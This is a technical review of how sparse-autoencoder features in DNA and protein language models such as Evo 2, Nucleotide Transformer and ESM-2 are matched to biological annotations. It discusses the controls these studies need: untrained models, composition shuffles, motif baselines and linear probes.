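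Training may not take a DNA model far beyond representing single tokens. In *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics*, Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić (2026) trained 15 models, each with 90 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Five were trained on English text, five on DNA with six-base tokens, and five on DNA with byte-pair tokens, which are strings of varying length that a compression algorithm builds from common pairs. The researchers measured how far each model's predictions for a hidden token were from treating all tokens as equally likely, with 12 bits meaning complete certainty. The distance was more than 10 bits for text, about 3 bits for byte-pair DNA and less than 1 bit for six-base DNA.

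Rochkoulets and colleagues also used Fisher information to estimate how strongly the data constrain each part of the model. It was concentrated in the token embeddings of the DNA models, but in the transformer layers of the text models, which relate tokens to one another. The researchers suggest that the DNA models may hardly use relationships between tokens. If so, an SAE on a trained DNA model would also find many latents for individual tokens. But their DNA models are fairly small and were trained only on plant genomes, so Nucleotide Transformer, which has larger versions and more varied training data, may use these relationships more.

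### Untrained models on genomic benchmarks

Benchmark results also suggest that pretraining helps DNA models less than one might expect. Vishniakov, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Genomic Foundationless Models*, compared seven DNA models with randomly initialized copies on 52 tasks and concluded that the random copies could match or surpass the pretrained models. A revised version, *Tokenization to Transfer*, still finds the random models surprisingly strong, but concludes that the benefit of pretraining depends on the tokenizer. Models that read single bases gain little, while models with longer tokens do seem to benefit.

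A summary of *Tokenization to Transfer* (2026) on the website Paper Notes lists how much pretraining improved models' scores on histone tasks, which involve predicting chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients (MCC), where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect classification. Pretraining raised the MCC by 0.014 for Caduceus and 0.031 for HyenaDNA, which both read single bases, and by 0.111 for a Nucleotide Transformer with 500 million parameters. A 580-million-parameter version of Mistral that also reads single bases gained 0.148, so the tokenizer can't fully explain the differences.

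In *DNA Language Models*, Karpinsky, Mozziconacci and Delcey (2026) later found that pretraining helped DNABERT-2, which uses byte-pair tokens, more. Without pretraining, its MCC fell from 0.56 to 0.42 on epigenetic marks, from 0.77 to 0.54 on promoters (the regions where transcription of a gene starts) and from 0.85 to 0.56 on splice sites. Pretraining made little difference to two convolutional networks that read single bases. One of them, U-Net, scored 0.82 on promoters with pretraining and 0.81 without it, both above the pretrained DNABERT-2's 0.77.

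According to the Paper Notes summary, pretraining improved DNABERT-2's score on histone tasks by only 0.059 in the earlier study. The two studies used different datasets, and Vishniakov and colleagues reportedly searched widely for good training settings for every model, including the random ones. An untrained model with poorly chosen settings makes pretraining look more valuable than it is. *DNAZEN* (2025) reports that starting from random weights was comparable to or slightly better than starting from DNABERT-2's weights on most epigenetic tasks, but that DNABERT-2's weights helped with splice sites and mouse transcription factors. However, DNAZEN has its own pretraining stage, so its random start is not an untrained baseline.

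These benchmark scores are only indirectly relevant to SAEs. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights using labelled examples, so a random model that does well afterwards may be good at learning the task even if its activations didn't match any annotations beforehand. In *The impact of tokenizer selection in genomic language models*, even GPT-Neo, a language model never trained on DNA, did significantly better than random on DNA tasks.

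A test without fine-tuning is more relevant here. In one described in the Paper Notes summary, a separate classifier had to sort sequences into nine gene types using each model's unmodified activations. When the activation vectors were long enough, five of the seven random models beat their pretrained versions. If this is right, the activations of untrained DNA models contain considerable usable information about annotations. A probe-based control for *Decode-gLM* would then need to include the random model's score, which is unlikely to be near chance.

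### Binding-site matches in HyenaDNA

Using a model that reads DNA one base at a time avoids the problem of six-base tokens, but controls are still needed. Guan, He and Zhang (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on the third layer of HyenaDNA, a small single-base model of the human genome. They scored the latents on chromosome 14 against binding sites from JASPAR, a database of transcription-factor motifs. They counted a latent as active when its activation exceeded 0.15 and calculated precision, recall and F1 for each base, following Simon and Zou.

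Some latents detected single bases with high precision. Others matched binding sites, including those of two C2H2 zinc-finger factors and one MADS-box factor, with relatively high precision but variable recall. The table above implies that a single-base detector could not match a rare site this precisely, so these latents must combine information from several bases. That doesn't necessarily require training, because HyenaDNA's convolutions mix neighbouring positions even when their weights are random.

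Guan and colleagues report none of the five standard comparisons, not even the one with raw dimensions. They filtered the annotations for quality and shuffled the order of the activations before training, but only to keep neighbouring positions out of the same batch. For the much larger Evo 2, *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* found SAE features more interpretable than raw dimensions on 42 of 55 evaluations.

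The labels also limit what a match can show. JASPAR's genome-wide sites are places where the sequence resembles a known motif, not places where anyone has observed binding. The usual way to find them is a position weight matrix (PWM), which gives every base a score at each position of the motif. The score of a candidate site $s$ with $L$ bases is

$$S(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log_2 \frac{p_i(s_i)}{q(s_i)},$$

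where $p_i(s_i)$ is how often known sites have that base at position $i$ and $q(s_i)$ is how often it occurs in the background. If 90 percent of known sites have a G where the background has 25 percent, a G adds 1.85 to the score. A base that only 2 percent of known sites have there subtracts 3.64. Everything above a cut-off counts as a site.

If a position weight matrix (PWM) generated the labels, the same PWM with the right cut-off would reproduce them almost perfectly. No latent can beat that baseline, and an F1 near 1 would show only that the latent has recovered the motif. Protein binding in a living cell depends on more than the motif, and most motif occurrences in the genome are unbound. Testing whether a model represents binding requires labels from binding experiments.

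### Controlling for composition

Even with experimental labels, a latent can match binding sites because of the DNA around them. Suppose a latent is active in 60 percent of windows rich in G and C, and in 10 percent of other windows. If 80 percent of bound windows are GC-rich but only 20 percent of the genome is, the latent is active in 50 percent of bound windows and 20 percent of random ones. It is therefore 2.5 times as common at binding sites, even though it doesn't represent the motif. If the analyst compares the bound windows with a set of unbound windows in which 80 percent are also GC-rich, the difference disappears because the latent is active in 50 percent of both groups.

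Repeats cause a similar problem. The human genome contains many near-copies of certain sequences, and a motif inside one of these sequences will occur in every intact copy. A latent for the repeat will therefore match the motif. This could affect Guan and colleagues' zinc-finger results, since many human C2H2 zinc-finger proteins bind repeats.

Shuffling the sequence is another way to control for composition. The simplest shuffle puts the bases in random order, which keeps the number of each base. But in human DNA, C is followed by G far less often than expected from the base frequencies, so a simple shuffle creates more CG pairs than real DNA has. A latent may respond differently to real and shuffled DNA for that reason alone.

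A dinucleotide shuffle also preserves the number of each pair of neighbouring bases. For example, AACAGA can become AGACAA, because both contain AA, AC, CA, AG and GA once each. It can't become AAAACG, which has the same bases but introduces a CG pair. A program generates these sequences by treating each base as a point and each pair as an arrow between two points, then finding a random route that uses every arrow exactly once. If a latent is as active on the shuffled sequences as on the originals, it is probably responding to composition.

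A latent that detects a single six-base token would pass the base-shuffling test, since shuffling bases breaks up the token. Researchers using Nucleotide Transformer would also need to shuffle whole tokens, which changes only their order. A latent that detects one token should then stay about as active, while one that depends on a longer site or on context should become less active.

### Counting strings and scanning for motifs

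Shuffles show whether a latent depends on the order of bases, but not whether a language model is needed to capture that dependence. To test that, an analyst can score simple detectors the same way as latents. A k-mer is a string of $k$ bases. The analyst could treat each of the 4,096 possible 6-mers as a unit that is on wherever the string occurs, and run them all through the same F1 search.

These strings can start at any position, unlike Nucleotide Transformer's tokens. The AGATAA detector would find all 1,465 sites in the earlier example instead of 244, raising F1 from 0.29 to 1. If SAE latents can't cover more annotations than these 4,096 strings, the matches are weak evidence that the model learned anything complex. For longer or more variable sites, a PWM is the stricter baseline because it allows for different bases at each position.

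Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *The Mechanistic Invariance Test*, applied several of these controls to the outputs of DNA models. They studied *E. coli* promoters, which have two short motifs about 17 bases apart. If one motif is weak, extra elements elsewhere in the promoter, including an AT-rich stretch upstream, can compensate, but only if they are in the right place.

Cheng and Zhang compared three kinds of artificial promoter: broken ones, broken ones with compensating elements, and scrambled ones that had the same bases as the compensated promoters but with the AT-rich element in the wrong place. They then checked which of two promoters each model assigned a higher probability.

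| | Prefers compensated to broken | Prefers compensated to scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA | 63% | 48% |
| Evo 2, 1 billion parameters | 60% | 46% |
| Nucleotide Transformer, 500 million parameters | 54% | 40% |
| 6-mer frequencies | 43% | 50% |
| PWM with fixed positions | 100% | 98% |
| PWM without position information | 63% | 56% |

Results on the scrambled promoters suggest that HyenaDNA responds to base composition, although it appears to detect compensation to some degree when compared only on broken promoters. In a separate test, the probability that three models assigned to a sequence rose with its AT content, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96.

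Cheng and Zhang built the rules of the test into the PWM, which makes its near-perfect score less remarkable. A second version, with rules about spacing and order but no fixed positions, still scored the compensated promoter above the scrambled one 92 percent of the time. Both mainly show that the task can be solved with very few parameters. The test doesn't rule out that a model represents promoter elements internally, because it measures only the overall probability of a sequence. But a latent that matched "promoter" in one of these models would need a composition control before anyone could accept the label.

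### Binding features that survive the controls

In *Causal dictionary learning reveals and validates transcription-factor binding features*, Ali (2026) trained TopK SAEs on Nucleotide Transformer and DNABERT-2 and applied composition controls to the latents. Ali found thousands of latents that corresponded to transcription-factor motifs. Comparing latents with PWMs alone was unreliable because GC content and repeats produced hundreds of spurious matches.

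Ali therefore compared sequences with similar composition and used data on where transcription factors bind. These controls distinguish a latent that responds to binding sites from one that responds to GC-rich DNA or one that responds to every copy of the motif, bound or not. Guan and colleagues could make neither distinction, because their labels came from motifs and they had no background sequences matched for composition.

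Ali then ran a causal test, removing one latent's direction from the activations while the model was running and measuring how the model's predictions changed. The test covered three transcription factors (CTCF, GATA1 and REST) in both models, with 15 latents for each of the six combinations. Between 7 and 14 of the 15 latents passed in each combination, so 49 to 77 of the 90 passed overall. Neither scrambled binding labels nor randomly chosen latents produced a detectable signal.

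That result is strong compared with the controls in most annotation studies. If each latent had a 5 percent chance of passing by luck and the tests were independent, the chance of at least 7 of the 15 passing would be about 3 in a million. The results with scrambled labels also make it less likely that a flaw in the procedure let almost anything pass. However, Ali selected which latents to test, so the pass rate can't be extended to the thousands that resembled motifs.

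Ali interprets the surviving latents as representing binding in particular cell types, but the models receive only DNA, which is essentially the same in every cell type. A latent can distinguish sites bound in one cell type only through nearby sequence, such as motifs for other proteins active in that cell type. That would be useful for a model to learn, but the reliance on nearby sequence makes the quality of the matching crucial. Matching on GC content and repeats could still leave differences in CG pairs or other short strings.

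The abstract does not mention an untrained model, and random latents from the same SAE are not a substitute for one. Removing a direction from an untrained model would also change its outputs. If those changes differed between bound and unbound sequences, the matching would have missed some other difference between the sequences, because an untrained model has not learned about binding. Running Ali's procedure on a randomly initialized Nucleotide Transformer would be a useful check on both the composition matching and the six-base tokens.

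### Matches that change from layer to layer

*Hidden State Genomics*, a May 2026 preprint, gives another reason for caution about correlations. The researchers trained SAEs on all 24 layers of a 500-million-parameter Nucleotide Transformer and compared the latents with reference data on gene regulation. The resulting annotations were inconsistent across layers, and the researchers judged them insufficient for causal interpretation.

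Layers do different things, so some inconsistency between them is expected. But this affects how to interpret a total such as *Decode-gLM*'s 100 annotations, which combines several layers and model sizes. If an annotation has a 5 percent chance of a false match in any one layer, its chance of at least one false match across 24 independent layers is 71 percent. The chance is lower if the layers resemble one another. Reporting how many annotations match in most layers, for both the trained and the untrained model, would be more informative than the total.

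*Hidden State Genomics* used interventions instead, as Ali did. It looked for latents that distinguish DNA that binds cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug, from DNA that does not, then tested the candidates with interventions and a separate binding classifier. Latents associated with binding shifted the predictions, and their effects added to those of other binding signals in the sequence. Other latents, which the paper calls suppressive, could make the predictive signal collapse. The paper concludes that the model represents detailed local sequence patterns better than complex regulatory logic.

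A simple baseline could predict cisplatin binding very well, because the drug mainly attaches to neighbouring Gs. A latent that tracks the number of GG pairs would help predict binding, and changing it would also affect the classifier. Counting GG pairs directly, or comparing sequences with equal numbers of them, would show how much the latents add beyond that count.

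## Evo 2 features compared with raw dimensions and trained classifiers

Like HyenaDNA, Evo 2 reads DNA one base at a time. The Arc Institute and its partners trained it on about 9 trillion bases from all domains of life. Other researchers have since compared Evo 2's SAE features with its raw dimensions and tested one published feature against a trained classifier.

### Searching from the annotation

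Simon and Zou scored every latent against every concept. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, started from one annotation at a time and looked for latents that were more active inside it than outside. In its simplest form, this contrastive feature search ranks each latent $j$ by

$$D_j = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} z_{ij} - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} z_{ij},$$

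where $z_{ij}$ is the latent's activation at position $i$, $A$ is the set of annotated positions and $B$ is a set of positions outside the annotation. The subtraction matters because the most active latent inside *E. coli* genes might simply mark bacterial DNA and be just as active between genes.

This difference in mean activation depends on how strongly a latent activates as well as how accurately it matches the annotation. Suppose an annotation covers 5 percent of positions. One latent activates at 10 on 30 percent of the annotated positions and 10 percent of the others, so its difference is 2. Another activates at 1 on 90 percent of the annotated positions and 1 percent of the others, so its difference is 0.89. The search ranks the first latent higher, although its F1 is 0.19 and the second latent's is 0.86, so the feature it finds may not be the best match in the SAE.

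The SAE has 32,768 latents for 4,096 raw dimensions, with an average of 64 latents active per base. Brixi and colleagues trained it on layer 26 of the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, which has 32 layers. Goodfire, the interpretability company that worked on the project, reports in *Interpreting Evo 2* that this layer had the most interesting biological features on an initial inspection. Other researchers used the search in *G4SAINT enables interpretable prediction of RNA G-quadruplex binding proteins* to find latents in the protein model ESM-2 that correspond to RNA-binding domains.

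### Controls in the Evo 2 paper

The best-controlled example is a latent for frameshifts, mutations that shift the three-base reading frame of a gene. Brixi and colleagues chose it using 100 human sequences and measured its precision and recall on 500 others. They also excluded latents that ranked among the top 20 for milder mutations, so the chosen latent is unlikely to respond to just any change in the sequence.

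For exons and introns, they scored each latent by summing its activation inside the annotation and subtracting three times its activation outside. A latent therefore scored above zero only if more than three quarters of its activation fell inside. They inspected the highest-scoring latents by eye, picked one for each type of region and calculated its F1 on 1,000 human genes.

These F1 scores depend partly on how common each annotation is and how it is labeled. Introns fill most of a typical human gene, and if they fill 90 percent of the test sequence, a latent that is always on has an F1 of 0.95 for introns. For exon starts, the search used the first 50 bases of each exon as the label, but the final score used the first 25 because the latent tended to be active there. A latent that is on at exactly those 25 bases would score 0.67 with the original label and 1 with the adjusted one.

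Brixi and colleagues also applied the exon and intron features to a gene from the woolly mammoth, which was not in Evo 2's training data. The training data did include the African elephant, though, and they derived the mammoth's exon positions from the elephant's. The test therefore shows that the features tolerate small differences between related species, but not that they work on a genome with no close relative in the training data.

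Feature f/19746, the one other researchers later tested, marks prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into bacterial chromosomes. Brixi and colleagues found it by comparing prophages with the surrounding bacterial DNA in 100 genomes. geNomad, a program that detects viral sequences, labeled the prophages. Brixi and colleagues then compared the feature's activity in prophages with its activity in bacterial segments of the same length from the same genome. This controls for differences between genomes, but not for differences in base composition between a prophage and its host.

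The feature was also active in a CRISPR array, where bacteria store short pieces of viral DNA, called spacers, between repeated sequences. Brixi and colleagues found that it stayed active when they scrambled the spacers, and took this as evidence that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses rather than just memorizing viral sequences. But scrambling destroys the viral sequence. The feature must therefore respond to something else in the array, perhaps the neighbouring repeats, so "prophage" is at best an incomplete label for it.

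The paper's account of its SAE work includes no comparison with raw dimensions, an untrained model or shuffled labels. The raw-dimension comparison came later.

### Winning on 42 of 55 evaluations

*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, an ICML poster, compared Evo 2's SAE features with its raw embeddings on 55 evaluations based on human genome annotations. The SAE features were more interpretable on 42 of them, and 26 had an F1 above 0.7. The abstract does not include the margins, the results on the other 13 or the scoring method for the raw embeddings.

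The scoring matters because "raw embeddings" could mean the best single coordinate or a classifier that uses all of them. If it means the best coordinate, the larger number of latents could explain many of the wins. The SAE of Brixi and colleagues has eight latents for every raw dimension. If latents and raw dimensions were equally good on average, the best unit would be a latent in eight out of nine evaluations, or about 49 of 55. Near-duplicate latents reduce this advantage. If the eight latents per raw dimension amounted to only about three independent candidates, latents would be expected to win about 41 evaluations, close to the actual result.

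The SAE features could still be better, because a count of wins gives a lead of 0.001 the same weight as a lead of 0.3. If the latents won by wide margins and lost by narrow ones, the number of candidates would be a poor explanation for their advantage. If the best coordinate clearly beat every latent on a concept in any of the 13 remaining evaluations, the SAE probably lost that information or split it between several latents.

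The 0.7 threshold is also hard to interpret without knowing how common each annotation was in the test data, because it is difficult to reach only for rare labels.

Training the SAE on several species and longer stretches of DNA also improved the recovery of human annotations, and intermediate layers gave the most interpretable features. Raw dimensions offer no comparable choice of training data, so a fair comparison would require choosing the SAE on one set of annotations and counting wins on another.

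### One prophage feature on 80 genomes

*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested f/19746 on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 known prophages. The labels came from published datasets annotated by experts, so the test did not depend on the geNomad labels originally used to choose the feature.

They scored the results by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the measure from the histone tasks, which uses all four counts of right and wrong answers:

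$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

TN is the number of unlabelled segments that the detector correctly leaves out. An MCC of −1, the lowest possible, means every answer is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 segments belong to prophages, and a detector flags 60 segments, 40 of them correctly. Its MCC is 0.71 and its F1 is 0.73. The two measures differ more for common labels. If 90 percent of segments have the label, flagging 90 percent of segments at random gives an expected F1 of about 0.9 but an MCC of about 0.

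| Detector | What it uses | Mean MCC |
|---|---|---|
| geNomad | Similarity to known viral genes and a neural network | 0.794 |
| Classifier on Evo 2 | All dimensions of its embeddings | 0.680 |
| f/19746 | One latent | 0.636 |
| PhiSpy | An older prophage detection program | 0.585 |

This is a good average result for a single latent from an SAE trained without prophage labels, but performance varied widely between genomes. In some genomes the feature was active in the prophages and quiet elsewhere, while in others it was noisy throughout or active mainly outside the prophages.

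The scores also depend heavily on post-processing. Lindsey and colleagues normalized the signal within each genome, smoothed it, merged nearby hits and removed short ones. For the classifier, this raised the MCC from 0.439 to 0.680, a gain more than five times its lead over the latent. They searched for the best settings for each model. If they used the same 80 genomes for this search and for scoring, the scores are somewhat too high, and part of the gap between latent and classifier could come from how well the settings suited each signal.

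The classifier had its own disadvantage because its training data contained fewer confusing cases, such as decayed prophages and other mobile DNA, than whole genomes do. Lindsey and colleagues trained it on an equal mix of viral and bacterial fragments, after removing bacterial genomes with recognizable viral sequences. Brixi and colleagues chose the latent by comparing prophages with the DNA surrounding them, which is closer to the final test.

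Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Evo 2 may have learned too little about some groups of bacteria or may spread the prophage signal over several features, either of which could explain the latent's uneven performance. Comparing the latent and the classifier genome by genome would help distinguish these explanations. Both should fail on the same genomes if Evo 2 lacks the information, but the classifier should still do well where the latent fails if the information is spread over several features.

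Some apparent errors may also come from missing labels. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed 305 unlabelled regions that at least two models had flagged as viral. They judged 22 to be likely prophages and 92 to be possible ones. Most of the rest had weak viral signals or were other kinds of mobile DNA. Brixi and colleagues had noted that f/19746 was active on unannotated regions with prophage-associated genes, but the review by Lindsey and colleagues suggests that many such regions are not intact prophages.

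LAMBDA reports an untrained baseline for classifiers but not for the latent. On fragments of 8,000 bases, a linear probe scored 0.974 on Evo 2 and 0.704 on a copy with random weights. Training helps, but the random network still preserves much of the information that distinguishes viral from bacterial DNA. An SAE trained on the random copy might also have a latent that detects prophages to some extent. These fragment scores come from balanced data, so they aren't comparable with the 0.636.

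To test for the effect of base composition, Lindsey and colleagues shuffled the bases of each test fragment. The classifiers failed on the shuffled DNA, with scores falling to between about 0 and 0.13. But they did not train a classifier on the shuffled fragments, so the test doesn't measure how well one could do with base composition alone.

### Three comparisons and superposition

The Evo 2 studies bring together comparisons that answer different questions.

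| Comparison | What a difference can show | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Best latent and best raw dimension | One set of units matches the concept better than the other | More candidates on one side |
| Best latent and a linear probe on all dimensions | How much of the available information one latent captures | The probe learns from labels, and may overfit |
| Equal numbers of latents and raw dimensions | Which units are better, apart from their number | The method of selecting or grouping the latents |

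SAE features can match concepts better than raw dimensions do even without superposition, though researchers sometimes take such a result as evidence for it. Suppose a model has two dimensions and stores two concepts, with strengths $a$ and $b$. If the first coordinate is $a + b$ and the second is $a - b$, both coordinates respond to both concepts. An SAE that recovers $a$ and $b$ separately will match the concepts better than the coordinates do, although there are only as many concepts as dimensions. The random rotation that Bau and colleagues applied to an image network had a similar effect.

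A linear probe avoids this problem because it can find $a$ by adding the two coordinates. If the probe does much better than the best latent, the concept is available in the activations but the SAE has not isolated it in one unit. If they do about equally well, the latent captures nearly everything the probe can use. Neither result shows whether the concept's direction overlaps with others, because a probe can detect the concept whether or not it does.

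Probes could provide evidence for superposition if they accurately recovered more independent concepts than the model has dimensions. The existing evaluations test far too few concepts to show this. Evo 2 has 4,096 dimensions at layer 26, so it could store all 55 concepts in orthogonal directions.

A comparison with equal numbers could draw 4,096 SAE latents at random and test them against the 4,096 raw dimensions. If the latents still did better, they would be better units on average. This would again be evidence about which directions are useful, but not about whether the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. If the latents no longer did better, that would not be evidence against superposition, as with ESM-2, because the comparison would have left out seven eighths of the SAE's directions.

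A more direct test would compare two SAEs trained on the same activations, one with 4,096 latents, the same as the number of dimensions, and one with 32,768. If the larger SAE covered many more concepts on held-out DNA, and a random dictionary of the same size did not, that would be evidence for superposition. It would not be conclusive, because a larger SAE can also split one broad concept into narrower ones that happen to match more labels.

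### Equal numbers of candidates in pathology

*A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models* (Vilars, Trinh and colleagues, November 2026) compared eight models trained on tissue images with three trained on ordinary images. The team looked for SAE features that follow 52 cell identities, such as plasma cells. Their reference was gene activity measured in the same tissue. They also equalized the number of candidates and measured the effect.

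The SAEs had between 6,144 and 20,480 latents, depending on the width of the image model. A model with more latents has more chances to match, so Vilars and colleagues clustered each model's latents into 3,000 groups by the direction of their decoder columns.

Removing the grouping correction changed no model's score by more than 0.008 and left the ranking the same. In a separate test without groups, SAEs with four times as many latents as dimensions had a mean score of 0.309, and those with 16 times as many had 0.322. The lowest-scoring tissue model scored 0.067 higher than the best ordinary-image model.

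This makes sense for a correlation based on many observations. With 112,056 independent image patches, a latent unrelated to a cell identity would typically have an absolute correlation with it of about 0.003, and the highest among 20,480 such latents would be about 0.012. The real values will be higher because neighbouring patches resemble each other and many identities appear in only some of the tissue, but chance should still explain only a small part of strong matches.

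The number of candidates may matter more for annotations with a dozen examples, as in some protein tests. It also matters more when the measure is a count of wins, because a tiny advantage can decide the result. Vilars and colleagues equalized the number of candidates between models, not between latents and raw dimensions, so their result doesn't settle the comparison on Evo 2.

Vilars and colleagues also compared their groups with a linear probe on the 27 cell identities that appeared in at least two tissue sections. The probe's average correlation was 0.33 to 0.54, depending on the model, compared with 0.21 to 0.37 for the best group. The probe's lead is fairly convincing because the comparison favoured the groups. The researchers chose and scored each group on the same tissue, but they tested the probe on sections left out of its training.

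By contrast, for the hormone-producing cells of the pancreas, the best groups in three tissue models did better than probes on those models, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 compared with 0.09 to 0.34. The groups' advantage in selection may explain some of this gap. The probes may also have learned details of the section they were trained on that do not carry over to the next. So although a probe is a strong baseline, its score is not an upper limit on what a single feature can achieve.

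### Probes on language models

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison with probes, using language models, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They used 113 yes-or-no datasets on topics such as grammar, news headlines and historical figures. They ranked latents by the difference in mean activation between the two classes, much as in contrastive feature search, and trained a classifier on the top 16 or 128. As baselines, they trained five kinds of classifier on the model's full activations.

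For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on test data. They did this once with SAE classifiers included and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE classifiers slightly lowered the average test score. Including them did not help on average with scarce or unbalanced data either.

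SAEs' apparent advantage over the baselines shrank when a stronger baseline was added. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE classifiers using only the last token of a text beat the baselines on 2.2 percent of datasets. That share rose to 19.6 percent when they used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, then fell to 8.7 percent when they added a baseline that learns which tokens to weight.

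Taking the highest value of each raw dimension would have been a much weaker baseline, for much the same reason that fixed cut-offs suited ESM-2's latents better than its raw dimensions. The Evo 2 comparison could also have too weak a baseline if it scored raw dimensions with a procedure designed for latents.

Like the prophage feature, a latent for the phrase "living room" performed unevenly. Its AUC was 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after Kantamneni and colleagues changed the language of the prompts, and it was not active at all on the French phrase. A latent can therefore match a concept almost perfectly in the data used to find it and still represent only one form of that concept.

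A single latent did have an advantage over a trained probe when the labels were wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues used three language models to find labels that were probably wrong in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. On those sentences, one grammar latent agreed with the corrected labels more often than a probe trained on the original labels. A latent might have a similar advantage in biology, where many real prophages and protein domains are still unlabeled.

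Other researchers have reported better results for SAE classifiers, including some that combine tokens differently. A later review of this evidence in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) accepts that the stronger baseline reduced the SAEs' apparent advantage. It argues that the positive and negative findings need not conflict, because the studies differ in their models' representations, selected features, classifiers and baselines. It recommends holding the model, layer, data split, labels and tuning effort fixed while varying the other choices.

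For the prophage feature, the comparison would include the best latent, the best raw dimension and a linear probe, all selected or trained using the same labelled genomes and the same layer of Evo 2. All three would get the same amount of tuning for smoothing and filtering, on genomes kept out of the final test. Repeating the procedure on a copy of Evo 2 with random weights, using an SAE newly trained on that copy, would show how much of each score depends on what Evo 2 learned.

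## Protein features tested against shuffled residue labels

Neither Simon and Zou nor Brixi and colleagues compared their matches with shuffled labels, but Setlur and colleagues built their study of the smallest ESM-2 model around that comparison. They trained SAEs with 10,240 latents each on layers 2, 4 and 6, and tested every latent with five annotation methods. By their count, 86.5 to 94.6 percent of the latents in a layer have a significant annotation. However, most of these annotations predict the latent's activity poorly, and the study's shuffling method makes significance fairly easy to reach.

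### Five ways to annotate a latent

Two of the methods use InterPro labels. The protein-level method checks whether a latent is active on proteins that carry a label. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025) had earlier used a similar check. The residue-level method checks whether the latent is active inside the labelled stretch. A position method tries 22 simple rules, such as "first 10 residues" or "middle fifth of the chain". A motif method uses MEME, a program that finds recurring sequence patterns, on the residues around the latent's strongest activations.

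The geometric method is the study's main contribution. It takes a protein structure predicted by AlphaFold and describes the backbone around each residue with 44 numbers, including how sharply the chain bends and twists within 10 residues on either side and how many distant residues lie close by in space. Five of the numbers give the local mix of amino acids. A classifier made of 80 small decision trees then learns to predict from these numbers where the latent is active. The latent counts as active where its activation is above the 80th percentile of its nonzero activations, in up to 500 of the proteins where it responds most strongly. Setlur and colleagues got similar results with experimental structures, but they checked only seven proteins.

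For the residue-level methods, the p-values come from 100 shuffles of the active residues within each protein. A latent counts as annotated if its q-value, the p-value after the false-discovery-rate correction, is below 0.05.

| Latents with q below 0.05 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterPro label, whole protein | 56.1% | 56.8% | 56.7% |
| InterPro label, residues | 42.0% | 61.5% | 67.7% |
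| Position in the chain | 62.2% | 79.2% | 71.4% |
| Sequence motif | 69.3% | 77.6% | 77.2% |
| Geometry | 84.4% | 92.8% | 94.5% |
| Any method | 86.5% | 93.5% | 94.6% |

Shuffling within proteins screens out latents that match a labelled region only because they are on at every residue of the protein, like the hypothetical GlnD latent. Shuffling doesn't change an all-on pattern, so every shuffled copy scores as high as the real data and the match is not significant.

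The totals depend almost entirely on geometry. In layer 6, the other four methods together add only about 8 latents to those geometry covers. More than 500 latents in layer 2 were inactive by the end of SAE training, so they could not have passed any test. Nearly every latent that could pass therefore did, so passing provides limited information about any one latent.

### Significant but weak annotations

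Setlur and colleagues measured the strength of the geometric annotations separately, on 10,000 proteins held out of the original sample. They scored each annotation by the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which ranks residues by the classifier's prediction and averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1. A random ranking scores about the share of residues that are active, which here is around 0.01. The median for shuffled data was 0.007.

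| PR-AUC of geometric annotations | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 95.2% | 81.7% | 91.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 3.3% | 12.2% | 6.5% |
| Above 0.6 | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.6% |
| Latents at 0.3 or above | about 420 | about 1,740 | about 790 |
| As a share of all latents | 4% | 17% | 8% |

High coverage can occur with weak predictions because the p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the strength of the link. Suppose a latent is active on 1,500 of 150,000 residues, and the classifier selects the 1,500 residues it ranks as most likely to be active. About 15 of these would be active by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4. If 60 are active, the result is about 12 standard deviations above chance and no shuffle will come close, even though 96 percent of the selected residues are wrong.

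Such a latent has some connection with local geometry, but labeling it with a geometric pattern would be misleading. Almost anything that varies along a protein is slightly related to the shape of the chain. For example, a latent that only detects proline would probably pass the geometric test, because prolines interrupt helices, and a model with shuffled weights may well have such a latent. Setlur and colleagues did not test an untrained or shuffled-weight model, so we can't tell from their coverage figures how many of the geometric annotations depend on what ESM-2 learned.

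The lowest band is also very wide. An area of 0.25 is about 35 times the typical shuffled value and may reflect a real pattern that the 44 numbers describe incompletely, but the same band includes areas of 0.02, which are close to useless. Setlur and colleagues mostly discuss annotations above 0.3, where they found that the classifier relied far more on backbone shape than on the amino-acid mix. They give no such breakdown for the weaker annotations, which are the large majority.

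The same gap between significance and strength appears on metagenomic proteins, which are known only from DNA in environmental samples. Of the latents active on these proteins, 92 to 96 percent had a significant geometric annotation from the Swiss-Prot data. But the classifier reached a median PR-AUC above 0.5 on the new proteins for only 169 latents in layer 2, 376 in layer 4 and 420 in layer 6. Those are good results for these latents, because the classifier was not trained on the proteins. Silberg and colleagues had earlier found that 615 of 10,240 latents had active regions with consistent structures in metagenomic proteins. The two criteria differ, but only a few percent of latents meet either one.

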